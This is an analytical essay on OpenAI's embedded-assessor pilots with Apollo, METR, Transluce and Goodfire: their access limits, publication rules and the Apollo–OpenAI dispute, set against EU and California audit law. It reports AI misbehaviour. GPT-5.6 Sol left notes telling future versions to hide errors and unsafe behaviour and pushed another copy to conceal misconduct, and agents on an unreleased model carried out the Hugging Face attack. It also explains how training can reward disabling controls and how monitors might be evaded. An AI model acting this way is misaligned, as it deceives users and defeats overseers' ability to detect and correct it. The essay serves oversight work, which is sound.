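The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company agreed to host four organisations as *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices and systems for an agreed period. Embedded assessors can get evidence that they could not get by testing a finished model. But the developer still controls what they see, which staff they may question and part of what they may publish. By early December one of the four was publicly complaining about its access.

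### The promise of employee-like access

Outside evaluators have often received models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy in use, and the model may recognise the tests. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first problem, because most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model.

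In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with what the newsletter thezvi calls "employee-level access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

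### The four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff |
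| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, including at least one internal one, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training runs | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

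METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. It also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but the two had not settled the scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire's work is hard to call an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

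### Rules on interviews, redaction and disputes

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

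Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

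These rules may discourage the people with the most to report. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the Hugging Face investigators, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful around assessors.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three subjects. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. This right lets Apollo tell readers why they can't see some of the evidence.

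The fullest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it the unredacted report.

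Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Earlier in the year, METR had looser terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote each developer a private report, then published a report that drew on its tests of those models. The developers had to approve any non-public information it disclosed, but there was no blanket ban on publishing results about internal models. Under Transluce's terms, the Hugging Face investigators could have told the public very little about the model behind most of the attack.

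### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is assessing four claims about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. The claims are that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

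The first is a cause claim in negative form. To check it, Apollo needs to compare the rewards that different behaviours earned, because counting incidents can mislead. Suppose that a model earns an average reward of 0.2 on a task when it respects a control and 0.9 when it disables the control. In a simplified picture of training, each update multiplies the odds of disabling it by a factor that depends on the difference of 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the odds after k updates are

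odds = starting odds × e^(0.1 × 0.7 × k)

If the model disables the control in 1 attempt in 1,000 at the start of training, it does so in about half of its attempts after 100 updates. An auditor who read 100 transcripts from the start would have a 90% chance of seeing no subversion, even though training already rewarded it.

Apollo is due to receive results from reinforcement learning, along with the rewards and available reasoning, and to be able to query checkpoints. This is the right evidence for the runs it covers, but it can't rule out problems in other runs, and a model may carry over a tendency from an earlier stage of training. OpenAI has already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. To learn whether the rewards caused this, researchers would ideally retrain a model with different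 rewards.

The second claim is a behaviour claim if it covers only the tests that someone ran. Apollo can check it with the test inputs, the model version, the transcripts and tests of its own. Readers will probably take it as an absence claim, that the model is not inclined to subvert its developers. To support that claim, Apollo would also have to show that the tests can detect subversion, for example by running them on models with planted faults, and that the model did not recognise that it was being tested. Whether the model recognised the tests was in doubt in Apollo's earlier work on GPT-5.5.

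The third claim concerns a finite past, so auditors could settle it with complete records, as with Zhao's claim about approved emails, even though it sounds like an absence claim. They would need a log outside the models' control, a reader that recognises subversion, and a definition of subversion. The verdict may depend on that definition. If it covers GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to make another copy conceal evidence of misbehaviour, the claim is false for that model and could be true only of other models or periods.

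The fourth is mainly a frequency claim about the detector. Apollo could estimate the detection rate by mixing transcripts with known subversive reasoning into the ones the monitors read. The third claim depends heavily on this number. If monitors catch a share d of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that they miss all of k attempts is

(1 − d)ᵏ

If a model makes three independent attempts, a monitor that catches 90% of attempts has a 0.1% chance of missing all three, and one that catches half has a 12.5% chance. But the attempts might not be independent, because a model that can subvert a control without writing down its plan might evade the monitor every time. Apollo therefore also needs to test whether models can subvert controls without visible reasoning.

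### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo could at most test the first claim for that part of the model's training, and it would have little basis for a verdict on internal use.

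Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's account that the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks continued.

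The two accounts may describe the same access. Apollo's first stage covers only training, so an initial grant limited to one training run fits the agreement. Apollo may still doubt that it will get the access it needs for later stages. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagree. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, which would help settle a dispute like this one.

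Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, called the access "insufficient" in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if it listed the missing evidence, because OpenAI could not present the assessment as a pass.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values conversations with staff because they expose an evaluator's blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for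 two of the evaluators who studied the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and dictates different terms to each. thezvi welcomes the pilots as a first step but notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems to me the most serious gap, because those are process claims, which are the easiest to audit.

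METR's October proposal for alignment assessments is a more precise benchmark than "employee-like". It calls for outsiders to run experiments, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wants to survey misalignment broadly to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than this. A study of the largest run could still find serious faults, but it can't show how common they are across the company's models.

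OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

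Some limits are reasonable, because training code is valuable to competitors and giving an outsider an employee's full permissions creates another way to steal it. Security can justify supervised computers and vetted staff, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator who is already allowed to see the code can't hear from an employee who wants to talk to her about it. The pilots give outsiders much more access than querying a finished model would, but they fall short of what Altman promised.

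### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments either, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the developer, but the developer still decides whether to invite the evaluator back. The investigators admitted that this concern affected their Hugging Face report.

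OpenAI must also approve the participating Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its published protocols also cover conflicts and cooling-off periods. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare those conditions with other evaluators'. Because all four assessors have contracts with OpenAI, Birhane and colleagues would class them as internal auditors.

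### Access that a developer can't refuse

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI wrote that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology companies signed this voluntary accord in September, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that chooses its auditor and negotiates the scope can call the result an independent assessment, and an outsider who disagrees cannot challenge that in court.

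The EU's AI Act gives a public authority much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, and this can include the source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

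These powers are for investigations and don't place an evaluator in every company. For routine work, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice that asks developers to use outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, so it may not cover a research model that a company doesn't release.

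The EU's Digital Services Act sets a third arrangement, in which very large online platforms must undergo and pay for an independent audit every year.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the company must open | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | OpenAI covers Transluce's computing; METR and Transluce take no fee | What OpenAI agrees to share | A public report after redaction; the board committee gets Transluce's full version |
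| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | The Commission, for the experts it appoints | Documents and access to the model, including source code | Orders to reduce risk, restriction or withdrawal; fines |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | Data, premises and answers to questions | A written response within a month; the Commission can also open a case |

The Digital Services Act has the same weakness as New York's hiring law, because the company hires its own auditor. The Act partly compensates with detailed rules on independence. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, can't work for it for more than ten years in a row, and can't charge a fee that depends on the result.

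California has tried other ways to make auditors accountable. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how far they used outside evaluators when they assessed catastrophic risks, but lets them decide whether to use any. SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain protection in some lawsuits. A developer that received a bad finding would lose that protection. Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, so the scheme would depend heavily on how readily the state withdrew its approval. AB 1405, another bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not require any audits.

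Lawsuits can also open records. California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, and according to ITPro the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such cases, a court can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify, including people OpenAI has not put on a list. But the process takes years and usually begins after the harm, and much of the evidence may stay under seal.

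Legal powers can remove a company's veto, but they don't make a model easier to understand. A Commission expert with the source code would face the same difficulty as Apollo in showing that training had not encouraged subversion. The pilots also give assessors daily contact with engineers who know which records matter, which a legal demand for documents usually doesn't. A law could require developers to host assessors appointed by a regulator, and let the regulator settle disputes about access. It would have to specify the access in some detail, or the regulator would face the same argument as Meinke and Chen.

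### Verdict on the embedded assessments

| Kind of claim | What the agreed access could settle | What stays open, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Which alignment tests OpenAI ran, among those Transluce may review | Whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, because no assessor has that task |
| Behaviour | How models acted in the transcripts and tests that the assessors examine | For the public, how internal-only models behaved in Transluce's tests, because it can't publish those results |
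| Frequency | How often misbehaviour appears in METR's chosen run, if METR's methods recognise it | The rate in other runs and in internal use, because the agreed scope may not cover them |
| Cause | Whether rewards in the runs examined favoured subversion | Whether earlier training produced the tendency, because testing this needs other runs and probably retraining |
| Absence | "Training did not incentivise subversion" can be refuted by one run in which it did | The same claim can't be supported from one run, and "models have not attempted subversion" needs complete logs and a detector with a known miss rate |
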